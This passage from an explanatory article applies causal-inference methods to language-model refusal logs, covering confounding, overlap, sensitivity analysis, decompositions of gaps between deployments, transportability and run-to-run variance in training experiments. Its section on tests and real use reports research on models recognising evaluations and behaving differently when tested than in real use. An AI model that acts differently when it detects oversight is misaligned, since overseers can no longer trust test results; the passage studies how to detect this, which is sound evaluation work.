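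It is also unclear which users the figures describe. Kireyev defines the estimand as the effect on the conversations that received a refusal, but the formula for the main estimator averages over all the conversations in the pool. For the invented assistant, averaging over all conversations instead of only those with a refusal would give −10 points instead of −16.

Three other estimators served as checks. One matched conversations on the moderation score alone, one matched nearly identical prompts, and one dropped conversations whose treatment was too predictable. Each is vulnerable to different modelling errors, so their agreement is some evidence that such errors did not produce the result. But all four estimators require the 1,025 numbers to capture every confounder, and Kireyev acknowledges that their agreement is no evidence that they do. The embedding might miss a marker of a *jailbreak*,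 a prompt designed to defeat the safety rules, which could affect both the refusal and the user's persistence. LMSYS also let users change the temperature and did not record their choices. WildChat used a fixed temperature, and each of its sets came from a single version of a model, so model updates could not confound the comparison within a set.

If the model is still available, an analyst can do better than an embedding. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes using the model's own randomness more directly. In one version of the method, the analyst sends each logged prompt and its context to the same model several more times, without showing anyone the new responses. If 6 of 20 responses are refusals, the probability of a refusal for that prompt is about 30%. The analyst doesn't have to work out what made the model refuse,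 because the repeated responses already reflect its entire input.

The other version needs only one extra response per prompt and the relative probability of the two responses. Given those two responses, the one the user saw was selected at random with known odds, so each conversation is a small randomised experiment. Athey and colleagues show that this identifies the effect even if unobserved confounders influence both the responses and the user's reaction. The estimate applies to responses as the model writes them, so if its friendly responses also tend to be longer, the estimate combines the effects of friendliness and length. The method cannot show the effect of a user's stated profession, because the user, not the model, chose what to state.

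### When one kind of prompt is missing

Kireyev left Llama-2-13b-chat out of the main results because it refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few answered ones for comparison. The problem is worse if a whole cell of the table is empty. Suppose the users who state a profession ask only high-risk questions, while 20% of the other users' questions are high-risk. The groups are still equally large, so 60% of all questions are high-risk and 40% are low-risk.

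For the high-risk questions, the logs contain both versions, and the effect is 40 − 60 = −20 points. For the low-risk questions, the refusal rate is 5% without a profession and unknown with one. Call the unknown rate *u*. The overall effect in points is

$$0.6 \times (-20) + 0.4 \times (u - 5)$$

The rate u must lie between 0 and 100%, so the effect lies between −12 − 2 = −14 points (u = 0) and −12 + 38 = +26 points (u = 100). More logs of the same kind would not narrow this 40-point range, because its width equals the share of questions for which one version is missing.

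The analyst can still calculate the effect on the users who state a profession, which is −20 points, because all of their questions have counterparts among the other users. The analyst can also narrow the range for the overall effect by assuming that stating a profession never makes the assistant refuse more. Under that assumption, *u* is at most 5% and the overall effect must lie between −14 and −12 points, but it could fall outside this range if the assumption is wrong.

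Regression software will usually give a single figure here without any warning. A regression with one coefficient for the profession and one for risk fits the three observed refusal rates exactly and estimates the effect at −20 points for every question. That estimate is outside the possible range, because it implies a refusal rate of −15% for low-risk questions with a profession.

Rare combinations cause trouble too, because a few prompts receive very large weights. The *effective sample size* measures this by giving the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

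$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 prompts of the invented assistant, half of them high-risk and half of them with a profession, it falls quickly as the profession becomes easier to predict:

| Share stating a profession, high-risk and low-risk | Effective sample size of the 500 prompts with a profession | Smallest standard error for the overall effect |
|---|---|---|
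| 50% and 50% | 500 | 2.4 points |
| 80% and 20% | 320 | 3.0 points |
| 99% and 1% | 20 | 12.1 points |

The last column uses a theoretical lower limit on the variance of estimators that make no assumptions about the form of the refusal rates. The formula for this limit divides by the probability of each treatment, so the limit grows as either probability approaches zero.

Evaluations of language models can have the same problem. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) used stored answers to mathematics questions to estimate how well a system would do if it wrote N answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 at N = 1, where all questions counted equally, to about 25 at N = 256.

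A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee accurate estimates either. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tried to estimate the quality of several model configurations by reweighting one configuration's responses to 4,961 prompts. Evening out the weights raised the effective sample size to over 90% of the actual sample size, but the estimates were still very poor. Evening out the weights doesn't help much if the logs contain few responses like those the other configurations would have written. The doubly robust estimator also did no better than its outcome model alone, because the weights added only noise.

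### Why more features make overlap harder

An analyst who worries about hidden confounders will want to measure more features. But each new feature may also help predict who states a profession, and positivity fails if the features predict this too well. For example, among questions that mention "my patient" and use hospital abbreviations, there may be hardly any without a stated profession. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this as a tension between positivity and the assumption that there are no hidden confounders.

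D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how demanding positivity becomes. They study *strict overlap*, the requirement that every propensity lies between some η and 1 − η, where η might be 10%. Strict overlap limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. If the groups are equally large and the *p* features are uncorrelated within each group, with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between the groups' means can be at most

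$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)} - 4\right)}$$

At η = 10%, this limit is 0.84 standard deviations for ten features but only 0.08 for 1,025, the number Kireyev adjusted for. With that many features, the two groups would have to be almost the same on the average feature, as if someone had randomised the treatment. The limit is looser if the features are strongly correlated, as the numbers in an embedding may be.

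Strict overlap also implies that no classifier can guess the treatment from the features with an accuracy above 1 − η, so analysts can check for violations by training one. For example, if a classifier can tell from the rest of the prompt whether a user stated a profession with 97% accuracy, strict overlap does not hold at η = 10%, which would limit accuracy to 90%.

A common response is *trimming*, which means dropping the cases whose treatment is too predictable. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of cases left is at most the classifier's error rate divided by η. With 97% accuracy, at most 30% of the prompts would remain. The result would describe only those prompts, unless the effect is the same for everyone, which it isn't in the invented table.

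Another response is to assume that the treatment depends on only a few features. If stating a profession depends only on risk, then overlap in risk guarantees overlap in every other feature, however many the analyst records. But this assumption also implies that adjusting for risk alone removes the confounding, and the extra features were meant to make that claim more believable.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest a more promising approach: removing features that help predict the treatment but are not needed to remove confounding. For example, one version of the app might have a form that adds the user's profession to every prompt. Whether a user has that version would then predict the treatment almost perfectly. If the version has no other connection to refusals, adjusting for it leaves almost no overlap between treated and untreated prompts and removes no bias.

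### When the text contains the treatment

This problem is most extreme when an analysis adjusts for the full text of a prompt. The text includes the stated profession, so the propensity is 0 or 1 for every prompt and there is no overlap.

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that this overlap violation is often only apparent, because most of what reveals the treatment is unrelated to confounding. They use a language model to predict each text's outcome with and without the treatment, and replace the text with these two predictions. They then estimate the propensity from the predictions and use the doubly robust approach.

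In the invented table, every high-risk question would have the numbers 60% and 40%, and every low-risk question 5% and 5%. The analyst needs to know the risk and can tell it from these numbers, but cannot tell from them whether the user stated a profession. Texts with the same two numbers can be compared even if their wording reveals the profession.

This relies on three assumptions: the text contains all the confounders, overlap holds for the confounding part of the text, and readers perceive the treatment that the writer intended. The network must also accurately predict the outcome for a version of the text that does not exist, such as a nurse's question without any mention of nursing.

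Gui and Veitch first tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Confidence intervals based on the outcome model alone contained the true effect at most 2% of the time, when they should have contained it 95%. The new method's intervals contained it 57 to 87% of the time, which is much better but still too low.

They then applied it to real complaints to a consumer finance regulator. Polite complaints were 3.8 points less likely than others to receive a response within 15 days. After adjustment, the estimate was that politeness raised the chance by 20.0 points (interval 17.1 to 22.9). Gui and Veitch find this plausible because politeness ought to help. But adjustment moved the estimate by about 24 points, which implies very strong confounding, and given the simulations, the interval is probably too narrow. The outcome model alone gave almost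 the same estimate, 19.5 points, but both estimates use the same network, so this is not independent support.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make a related assumption about *reward models*, which developers train on people's choices between two responses to predict what people prefer. Hardly any pair of responses appears twice in such data, so positivity can't realistically hold for the exact texts. The paper instead assumes *latent sufficiency*, which means that a limited set of underlying features, such as truthfulness and length, accounts for the whole effect of the text on people's preferences. *Latent positivity* then requires only that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

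Even this weaker requirement can be hard to meet. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran an experiment in which the true preference depended on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions. They trained reward models on data where these two features had different correlations, then tested them on responses where the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% when the features were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. In the full dataset, the correlation between the two features is 0.63.

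Users' goals can also confound the data, because the same people often write the prompts and judge the responses. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions and may prefer more technical answers. In a second experiment, people who cared about helpfulness saw only ordinary requests, and people who cared about harmlessness saw only requests for harmful content. Three reward models were all less than 55% accurate at predicting each group's preferences on the other group's prompts, where guessing would give 50%. One of them was trained in a way that discouraged it from encoding the users' goals in its representation of the text. This helped considerably when the training data contained some mixed cases, but it could not make up for having none.

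Latent positivity therefore doesn't solve the problem of the empty cell in the invented table. It lets an analyst learn about one low-risk question with a profession from another, but those logs contain no such questions. Similarly, if a company includes a system prompt in every conversation with one of its products, no summary of the text can show how that product's users would have fared without the prompt.

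### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Analysts cannot use logs to verify that they have measured every confounder, an assumption that Stith and colleagues note is untestable in practice. They can use *sensitivity analysis* to estimate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

The simplest version reuses the calculation that produced the 33 points of bias. The bias from a hidden factor equals its effect on refusals multiplied by the difference in how common it is between the groups. Suppose an analyst compares only high-risk questions and finds that the refusal rate is 20 points lower when the prompt states a profession. Clinical language might be the real cause. To explain the whole difference, it would have to be 50 points more common in the prompts with a profession if it lowers refusals by 40 points, or 80 points more common if it lowers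 them by 25. A factor that lowers refusals by less than 20 points could not explain the whole difference, however unevenly it is distributed.

Kireyev used Rosenbaum's method for matched pairs, which gives a number, Γ (gamma). In a pair with the same measured features, a hidden confounder may make one case's odds of receiving the treatment up to Γ times the other's. When Γ = 1, chance alone decides which case receives it. The analyst increases Γ and checks whether the result would still be significant in the worst case, where the hidden confounder also predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

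Suppose the invented assistant's logs contain 500 pairs of high-risk questions, each with one question that states a profession and one that doesn't. On average, the assistant refuses only the question without a profession in 180 pairs and only the question with one in 80. If the profession had no effect and nothing was hidden, the 260 pairs would split about evenly. A hidden confounder could raise the expected share in the larger group to

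$$\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

A split of 180 to 80 remains significant at the 5% level until Γ reaches about 1.8. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the limit is about 1.3. It stays below 180/80 = 2.25 for any number of pairs. This limit on Γ therefore depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the effect, and a low value may only mean that the sample was small.

Kireyev treats a Γ of 3 or more as strong. Whether that is enough depends on which unmeasured confounders are plausible, and the measured ones can serve as a guide. If 80% of high-risk questions and 20% of low-risk questions state a profession, the odds of stating one are 4 to 1 for high-risk questions and 1 to 4 for low-risk ones, a 16-fold difference. An unmeasured confounder that strong could entirely account for a result that holds up to Γ = 3.

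## Why does a model behave differently in two deployments?

Suppose a company runs the invented assistant in two places. Deployment A is a public website where nobody states a profession and 20% of the questions are high-risk. Deployment B is a hospital's staff website, where 80% of the questions are high-risk. The hospital's website also adds "the user is a clinician" to every prompt. The assistant refuses 60% of high-risk questions in A and 40% in B, and 5% of low-risk questions in both. Overall, it refuses 16% of questions in A and 33% in B.

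This 17-point gap has two parts. B receives riskier questions, which raises its refusal rate, but the assistant is more willing to answer a high-risk question in B, which lowers it. Sobol indices and Shapley values for features don't separate these parts. As Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, these methods describe variation within one population, where the response to a given input is fixed.

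### Splitting the gap

Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates in two populations of different ages. Evelyn Kitagawa published a solution in 1955. Write p for the share of questions of kind *k* and r for the refusal rate on them, so that each deployment's overall rate is the sum of p × r. To split the gap, add and subtract the rate that A would have if it received B's questions:

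$$\bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A = \underbrace{\sum_k (p_k^B - p_k^A)\,r_k^A}_{\text{mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k^B\,(r_k^B - r_k^A)}_{\text{response}}$$

If deployment A received B's questions, it would refuse 49% of them. The difference in the mix of questions therefore adds 49 − 16 = 33 points to B's refusal rate relative to A's, and the difference in how the two deployments respond to the same questions changes it by 33 − 49 = −16 points. These figures equal the bias and the effect of stating a profession, respectively, in the usage logs.

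This version uses A's refusal rates as the reference for the mix. The analyst could equally use B's. With A's questions, B would refuse only 12%, so the mix contributes 33 − 12 = +21 points and the response 12 − 16 = −4. Kitagawa's formula avoids the choice by averaging the rates and the shares:

$$\bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A = \sum_k (p_k^B - p_k^A)\,\frac{r_k^A + r_k^B}{2} + \sum_k \frac{p_k^A + p_k^B}{2}\,(r_k^B - r_k^A)$$

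| Reference rates for the mix | Due to the mix | Due to the response |
|---|---|---|
| A's | +33 points | −16 points |
| B's | +21 points | −4 points |
| Average of the two | +27 points | −10 points |

The first two rows differ by 12 points because the assistant's leniency in B has a larger effect when more questions are high-risk. A three-part version reports this interaction between mix and response separately, giving +33 for the mix, −4 for the response and −12 for the interaction.

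In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a similar method for wage gaps, without knowing of Kitagawa's work. They used a regression for each group. If X̄ is a group's average on the features, *b* the coefficients and *a* the intercept, then

$$\bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A = (\bar{X}_B - \bar{X}_A)\,b_A + \bar{X}_B\,(b_B - b_A) + (a_B - a_A)$$

The first term is the effect of the mix, and the rest is the effect of the response. For the two deployments, X̄ is the share of high-risk questions, *b* is 55 points in A and 35 in B, and *a* is 5% in both, which gives +33 and −16 again. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods give the same result when the outcome is yes-or-no, the features are categories and the regression is linear. It also notes that Kitagawa's method needs only the shares and rates. So two hospitals could compare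 their assistants without showing each other any conversations.

### When the reference changes the conclusion

In the example, the mix raises refusals and the response lowers them whichever deployment's rates are used as the reference, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose the hospital tells the assistant to leave routine questions to a help desk, so that B now refuses 30% of low-risk questions and 10% of high-risk ones. Its overall rate is 14%, 2 points below A's. With A's rates as the reference, the mix contributes +33 points and the response −35. With B's, the mix contributes −12 and the response +10. Both signs flip because A refuses high-risk questions more often than low-risk ones, while B does the reverse. The averages, +10.5 for the mix and −12.5 for the response, don't show this reversal.

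Quintero and colleagues looked for such reversals in records of intensive-care patients, comparing the death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of the data. At least one component changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. Only two reversals with linear regression and 19 with TabPFN were statistically significant at the 5% level. In one subset, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for +2.1 points with women as the reference group and −0.7 with men. The second figure is indistinguishable from zero, so this case is better evidence that a finding can disappear when the reference group changes than that it can reverse.

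Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions. They doubt that the two directions correspond to different practical questions, at least when comparing hospitals, but for an assistant they often do. An operator who plans to send the staff's questions to the public website needs A's rates, while one who plans to open the staff website to the public needs B's.

### What the response part contains

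The response part can account for some of the gap even when the model is the same in both places, because it includes the effect of every input difference that the analyst didn't measure, as well as any change in the model or its settings. Here the weights are the same, and the assistant refuses fewer high-risk questions in B because of the sentence that the hospital's website adds. If the analyst had counted that sentence as a feature of the input, they would have attributed the whole 17-point gap to differences in the inputs.

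In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 61% when they used it in Maryland. Their method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to differences in how the features relate to employment, and about 2 points to differences in the population. They had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. After they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

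Their method is designed for many features, where two deployments may have few inputs in common. It compares responses only on a *shared distribution*, S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both places:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_A(x)\,p_B(x)}{p_A(x) + p_B(x)}$$

The gap then has three terms. With R(x) for the average outcome on input *x*,

$$\bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A = \left(E_S[R_A] - E_A[R_A]\right) + E_S[R_B - R_A] + \left(E_B[R_B] - E_S[R_B]\right)$$

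In the original example, S is half high-risk and half low-risk. Moving from A's questions to the shared ones adds 32.5 − 16 = 16.5 points, switching to B's responses subtracts 10, and moving to B's questions adds 33 − 22.5 = 10.5. The two mix terms sum to 27, the same as Kitagawa's average, because the shared mix happens to lie halfway between A's and B's.

Nobody knows p(x) for real prompts, so the analyst trains a classifier to predict which deployment each prompt came from. A prompt from A gets more weight the more it looks like one from B, and vice versa. The classifier's predicted probability is a propensity score with deployment as the treatment, so the method fails when positivity fails. If the classifier is always right, the deployments have no shared distribution. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) adapts double machine learning to Kitagawa's problem and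 also has to deal with groups that are too easy to tell apart.

Cai and colleagues suggest using the two mix terms to choose a remedy. A large first term means that the new setting has more of the hard cases already in the training data, so reweighting that data may be enough. A large last term means that the new setting has cases that were rare or absent in training, so new data is needed. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, the last term accounted for 17.2 points of a 17.4-point drop, and collecting data on older people helped. When young people were only overrepresented, the last term was still larger than the first (5.2 points compared with 2.0), yet reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The relative size of the terms is therefore only a rough guide, and Cai and colleagues call the division between them somewhat arbitrary.

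### Naming the mechanisms that changed

"The mix" can include many separate changes, such as older users, longer questions and a new language. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides a performance gap among all of them. The analyst draws a causal graph of the variables and treats each variable's dependence on its direct causes as one *mechanism*. The method estimates the model's performance under every combination of old and new mechanisms, then uses these estimates to calculate each mechanism's Shapley value, which is its share of the gap.

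Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and used in the South. The model's error, measured by the Brier score for predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The change in patients' ages accounted for 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data so that age would matter. When they put more older patients into the training data and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The two percentages need not match, because retraining changes the model, but the result supports choosing age as something to fix.

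The attributions depend on the causal graph, which the analyst generally cannot learn from the logs. In deployment B, the hospital's website adds the profession after the user has written the question, so the questions and the added sentence are two separate changes, with Shapley values of +27 and −10 points. The logs would look the same if the staff typed their profession themselves and, in any deployment, 80% of clinicians' questions and 20% of other people's were high-risk. The only change would then be in who the users are, and it would account for all 17 points.

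Zhang and colleagues also assume that the analyst has observed every variable in the graph and that the old setting contains every kind of case found in the new one. The second assumption fails for A and B because nobody in A states a profession.

More recent methods try to make fewer assumptions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does not require a detailed causal graph and looks for subgroups that an average would hide. The hospital with the help desk shows why this is useful. Its overall refusal rate was only 2 points below A's, but its rate was 50 points lower for high-risk questions and 25 points higher for low-risk ones. The paper's method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has become much worse off, through a change in either the mix of inputs or the response to them. It then tests whether a change in a few variables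 could account for this, and flags those it cannot rule out. With little data it can rule out few variables, so a flagged variable is only a candidate.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses only the response, and searches for the smallest set of features that would explain why the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. *TRACE* (2026) covers the case where a developer replaces one model with another and performance on the original data changes. It puts an upper bound on that change using four quantities, including how much the model changed and how far the inputs moved. Because they only give a bound, these quantities don't add up to the change as Kitagawa's two parts do.

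### Gaps between languages

Many deployments differ in language. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) studied performance gaps between languages, using seven open models, 15 benchmarks and 63 languages. Some of the benchmarks contain the same questions in every language, so any gap must come from how the model responds to them (or from the translation). Others have different questions in each language, so a gap may also come from differences in difficulty.

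They analysed nine benchmarks of knowledge and understanding separately from six of reasoning. Their statistical model first estimated an average effect for each benchmark, language and AI model. Once differences between benchmarks and AI models were accounted for, accuracy typically varied between languages by about 8 points for understanding and 9 for reasoning. They then added each language's script, family, amount of online text, and distance from English in grammar, sounds and location. This reduced the unexplained variance between languages by 79% for understanding (90% interval 57 to 93%) and by 92% for reasoning (73 to 99%).

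These percentages may be somewhat too high. If only one of the 63 languages uses a certain script, the term for that script can account for anything unusual about the language, whether or not the script causes it.

A fuller version of the analysis added two features of each pair of AI model and language. One was the number of tokens the model uses per word. The other was how similar the model's internal activations are when it processes the same sentences in that language and in English. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with accuracy 6.5 points higher for understanding and 9.4 points higher for reasoning, making it the best single predictor.

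Even then, particular pairs of model and language accounted for 6.9% of the variance in understanding and 9.4% in reasoning. A model can therefore be about 5 points better or worse in a language than its general ability, the language and all the measured features would suggest. Uppadhyay and colleagues think the cause is almost certainly the training data, which the developers have not disclosed. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The 6.9% and 9.4% are not comparable with the 79% and 92%, which are shares of the variance between languages. The components in the fuller analysis add up to 100% without the part that the measured features explain, so they appear to be shares of the variance those features left unexplained.

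All of these coefficients are associations. Nobody assigned scripts or activations to languages at random, and the features tend to occur together. For example, a large amount of good Spanish training text could make a model's Spanish activations more like its English ones and also make its Spanish answers more accurate. In that case, forcing the activations to be more similar might not improve accuracy. Uppadhyay and colleagues say in their limitations section that causal claims would require controlled training experiments, although elsewhere they call similarity to English a "lever" that developers could use.

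### When an effect carries over

A developer who has measured an effect in one deployment will often want to know how large it would be in another. This is the problem of *transportability*, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim formalised in 2011. Suppose an experiment on A's website randomly adds a stated profession to half of the prompts. Like any AMCE, the average effect it finds, −4 points, depends on the mix of questions. To predict the effect for a deployment with B's questions, take the effect at each level of the measured features X and weight it by how common that level is in B:

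$$E_B[Y(1) - Y(0)] = \sum_x E_A[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]\,P_B(X = x)$$

This gives −16 points. The overall effect does not carry over, but the separate effects on high-risk and low-risk questions do.

The formula requires A's experiment to have included every kind of question that B receives. It also requires the effect to be the same in both deployments once X is fixed, so X must include everything that changes the *size* of the effect and differs between the deployments. Randomisation doesn't ensure this, because it only balances the two groups within A. For example, if B's system prompt already instructs the assistant to treat every user as a clinician, stating a profession may have no effect there, and the prediction of −16 points would then be wrong even though the experiment in A was perfect. The only direct way to check whether the effect is the same in B is to run a small experiment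 there.

Older results also may not apply to current models. For example, the effect of a biography on Claude 3 Opus in 2024 carries over to a newer model only if the newer model's training has not changed how it responds to biographies, which is hard to believe.

### Tests and real use

A safety test is also a deployment, with its own mix of inputs. If a test contains only high-risk questions without a stated profession, the invented assistant refuses 60% of them, compared with 16% of questions on the public website. The 44-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of inputs and is no cause for concern.

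A difference in how the model responds to the same questions would be more worrying. Suppose the assistant recognised the test and refused 60% of high-risk questions there, but only 50% of the same questions on the public website. The website's overall refusal rate would be 14% instead of 16%, so a developer who monitored only the overall rate could easily miss the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave better in a test because someone is testing it, or worse because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

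There is good evidence that models contain the information needed to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models, and in every model the best classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Given one prompt of each kind, such a classifier would tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But test prompts also tend to differ from real ones in style and subject, and the classifiers may be detecting those differences.

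Another approach is to count how often a model says that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for the language model Beam, using a second model to read the responses. Beam mentioned being tested about as often on the safety tests as on prompts from real use, except on the jailbreak tests, where it sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. This is mildly reassuring about how realistic the other tests are, but the report acknowledges that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

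Neither measurement shows whether recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which compliance differed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which models' remarks about being tested had limited effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, also found that a model's detection of a test can diverge substantially from changes in its behaviour.

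To measure directly how signs of a test affect refusals, a developer could add typical signs, such as a fictional company name or a multiple-choice format, to a random half of the real prompts in the logs and compare the two halves' refusal rates. Because the split is random, both halves should contain a similar mix of prompts. But a multiple-choice format could change the model's answers even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

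## What has to hold before a training change can be called the cause?

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant releases a new version. It refuses 50% of high-risk questions from users who state no profession, compared with 60% before, and the other refusal rates stay the same:

| | No profession stated | Profession stated | Effect of stating one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk question, both versions | 5% | 5% | 0 |
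| High-risk question, old version | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| High-risk question, new version | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

After training, stating a profession when asking a high-risk question has half the effect on refusals that it had before, even though the assistant refuses users who state one exactly as often. Training can therefore change a feature's effect by changing how the assistant responds when the feature is absent.

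Whether an effect has changed can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If the new training had instead halved the odds of refusal for every kind of prompt, the two high-risk rates would have fallen from 60% to 43% and from 40% to 25%. The effect of stating a profession would have shrunk from −20 to −18 percentage points, but stating one would still have multiplied the odds of refusal by 0.44.

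The developer can send the same prompts to both versions, so a change in what users ask cannot explain the difference. But this comparison measures the effect of the whole release. The new version may have new training data, new human ratings of its answers and a rewritten system prompt, and the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference.

The difference could also come from chance variation between training runs. If the developer sends 10,000 high-risk questions without a profession to each version, the standard error of the difference is only 0.7 points, so these two models certainly differ. But suppose that refusal rates on such questions have a standard deviation of 5 points across models trained with the same data and settings. Two such models would then differ by 10 points or more 16% of the time. More prompts would not rule out this explanation, because the developer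 has only one model of each kind.

### The ideal experiment

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a training change precisely. A *training recipe*, ψ, is everything controllable that produces a model: the data, the architecture, the optimiser settings and the random seeds. The treatment *a* is a change to the recipe, and y(∅) is the outcome without the change. The *recipe-specific treatment effect* is

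$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = E[y(a) \mid \psi] - E[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

The ideal experiment trains many models with the change and many without it, then compares the averages.

The definition leaves some doubt about what the average covers. A seed is a number that determines a model's random starting weights or the order of its training data. If the recipe fixes the seeds, as the definition implies, the average covers only the variation that nobody can control. A developer usually wants the effect averaged over seeds too, since a benefit that appears with only one seed is of little use. Estimating that effect requires different seeds for the runs in each group.

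The number of runs depends on how much they vary. Suppose a change raises a score by δ = 3 points, and runs of the same recipe differ by a standard deviation of σ = 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 4}{9} \approx 7$$

runs, or 14 models in total. (The formula treats σ as known. Estimating it from the same few runs adds one or two per group.) An effect half as large would need four times as many. With only one run per group, the model with the change would score *lower* about one time in seven, despite the real improvement of 3 points. And if the change had no effect, the two scores would still differ by 3 points or more 29% of the time.

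### How much do runs differ?

A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI agents improve small language models and repeated the training with three seeds. For one 4-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations on the tests were between 1 and 3 points, so detecting a 3-point effect would take 2 to 16 runs per group. The largest was 6.9 points, which would take about 83 runs per group. These figures are rough because a standard deviation calculated from three runs is less than half the true value about a fifth of the time.

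Researchers often report the error that comes from testing a model on a limited number of questions, which is separate from the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports this error as ±3.4 points on its 1,000-question test. Variation between runs that differed only in their seed was roughly twice as large. The researchers had previously compared training recipes as though running the same one twice would give the same score.

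*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Results on how much the seed matters at this stage are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters using eight seeds, and found that accuracy on most tests varied greatly even when the data came in the same order and only the starting weights differed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 runs of Pythia, a family of open research models, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training mostly went the same way whatever the seed, but a few runs were outliers. If a study compared only two runs and one was such an outlier, the training change would appear to have a large effect.

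Averaging over many tests reduces the variation between random seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models benefit from a short first stage of training on artificial sequences. Across three seeds, the average score without this stage was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and adding it raised the score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. But on BLiMP, a test of grammar, the estimated effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that the extra stage harms grammar or that it helps, depending on the seed.

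*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports an even smaller standard deviation of 0.1 points for the average of ten tests. This figure probably understates the variation between complete runs, because the three versions of the model shared the same starting weights and the first 90% of training. To save money, the researchers repeated only the last 10%, with different data.

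None of these figures are for refusals, so a developer who studies refusals has to measure directly how much refusal rates vary. The developer can then reduce the number of runs needed by using each seed to train one model with the change and one without, because random variation shared by the pair cancels out when their scores are compared. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs about half as many runs. The developer can also test several changes in the same runs by choosing at random which changes each run includes, as a factorial experiment does with features of a prompt.

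### Four kinds of validity

Even seven runs per group are far too many for the largest models, whose developers can often afford to train only once. Researchers therefore use cheaper substitutes for the ideal experiment, and König and colleagues judge these by four kinds of validity, a classification from the social sciences:

| Validity | Question | How it could fail for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
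| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given the number of runs or cases? | The drop from 60% to 50% comes from an unusual seed |
| Internal | Is the difference an effect of the change? | The developer rewrote the system prompt at the same time |
| External | Is the effect the same for the recipe of interest? | The new data lowers refusals in a small model but not in a large one |
| Construct | Did the experiment change and measure the right things? | The developer wants to know about pretraining data, but adds the data in a short final stage |

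König and colleagues conclude that every substitute for the ideal experiment saves computing power by adding assumptions, some of which researchers cannot test. Their classification covers only the problems that a substitute adds. It leaves out the problem of a score that poorly measures what the researcher cares about, because the ideal experiment would have the same problem.

### Rewriting part of the training data

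One way to keep an experiment close to the ideal is to repeat only a short part of the training. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) did this with OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. The developers of these models have published the training data and many *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved during training).

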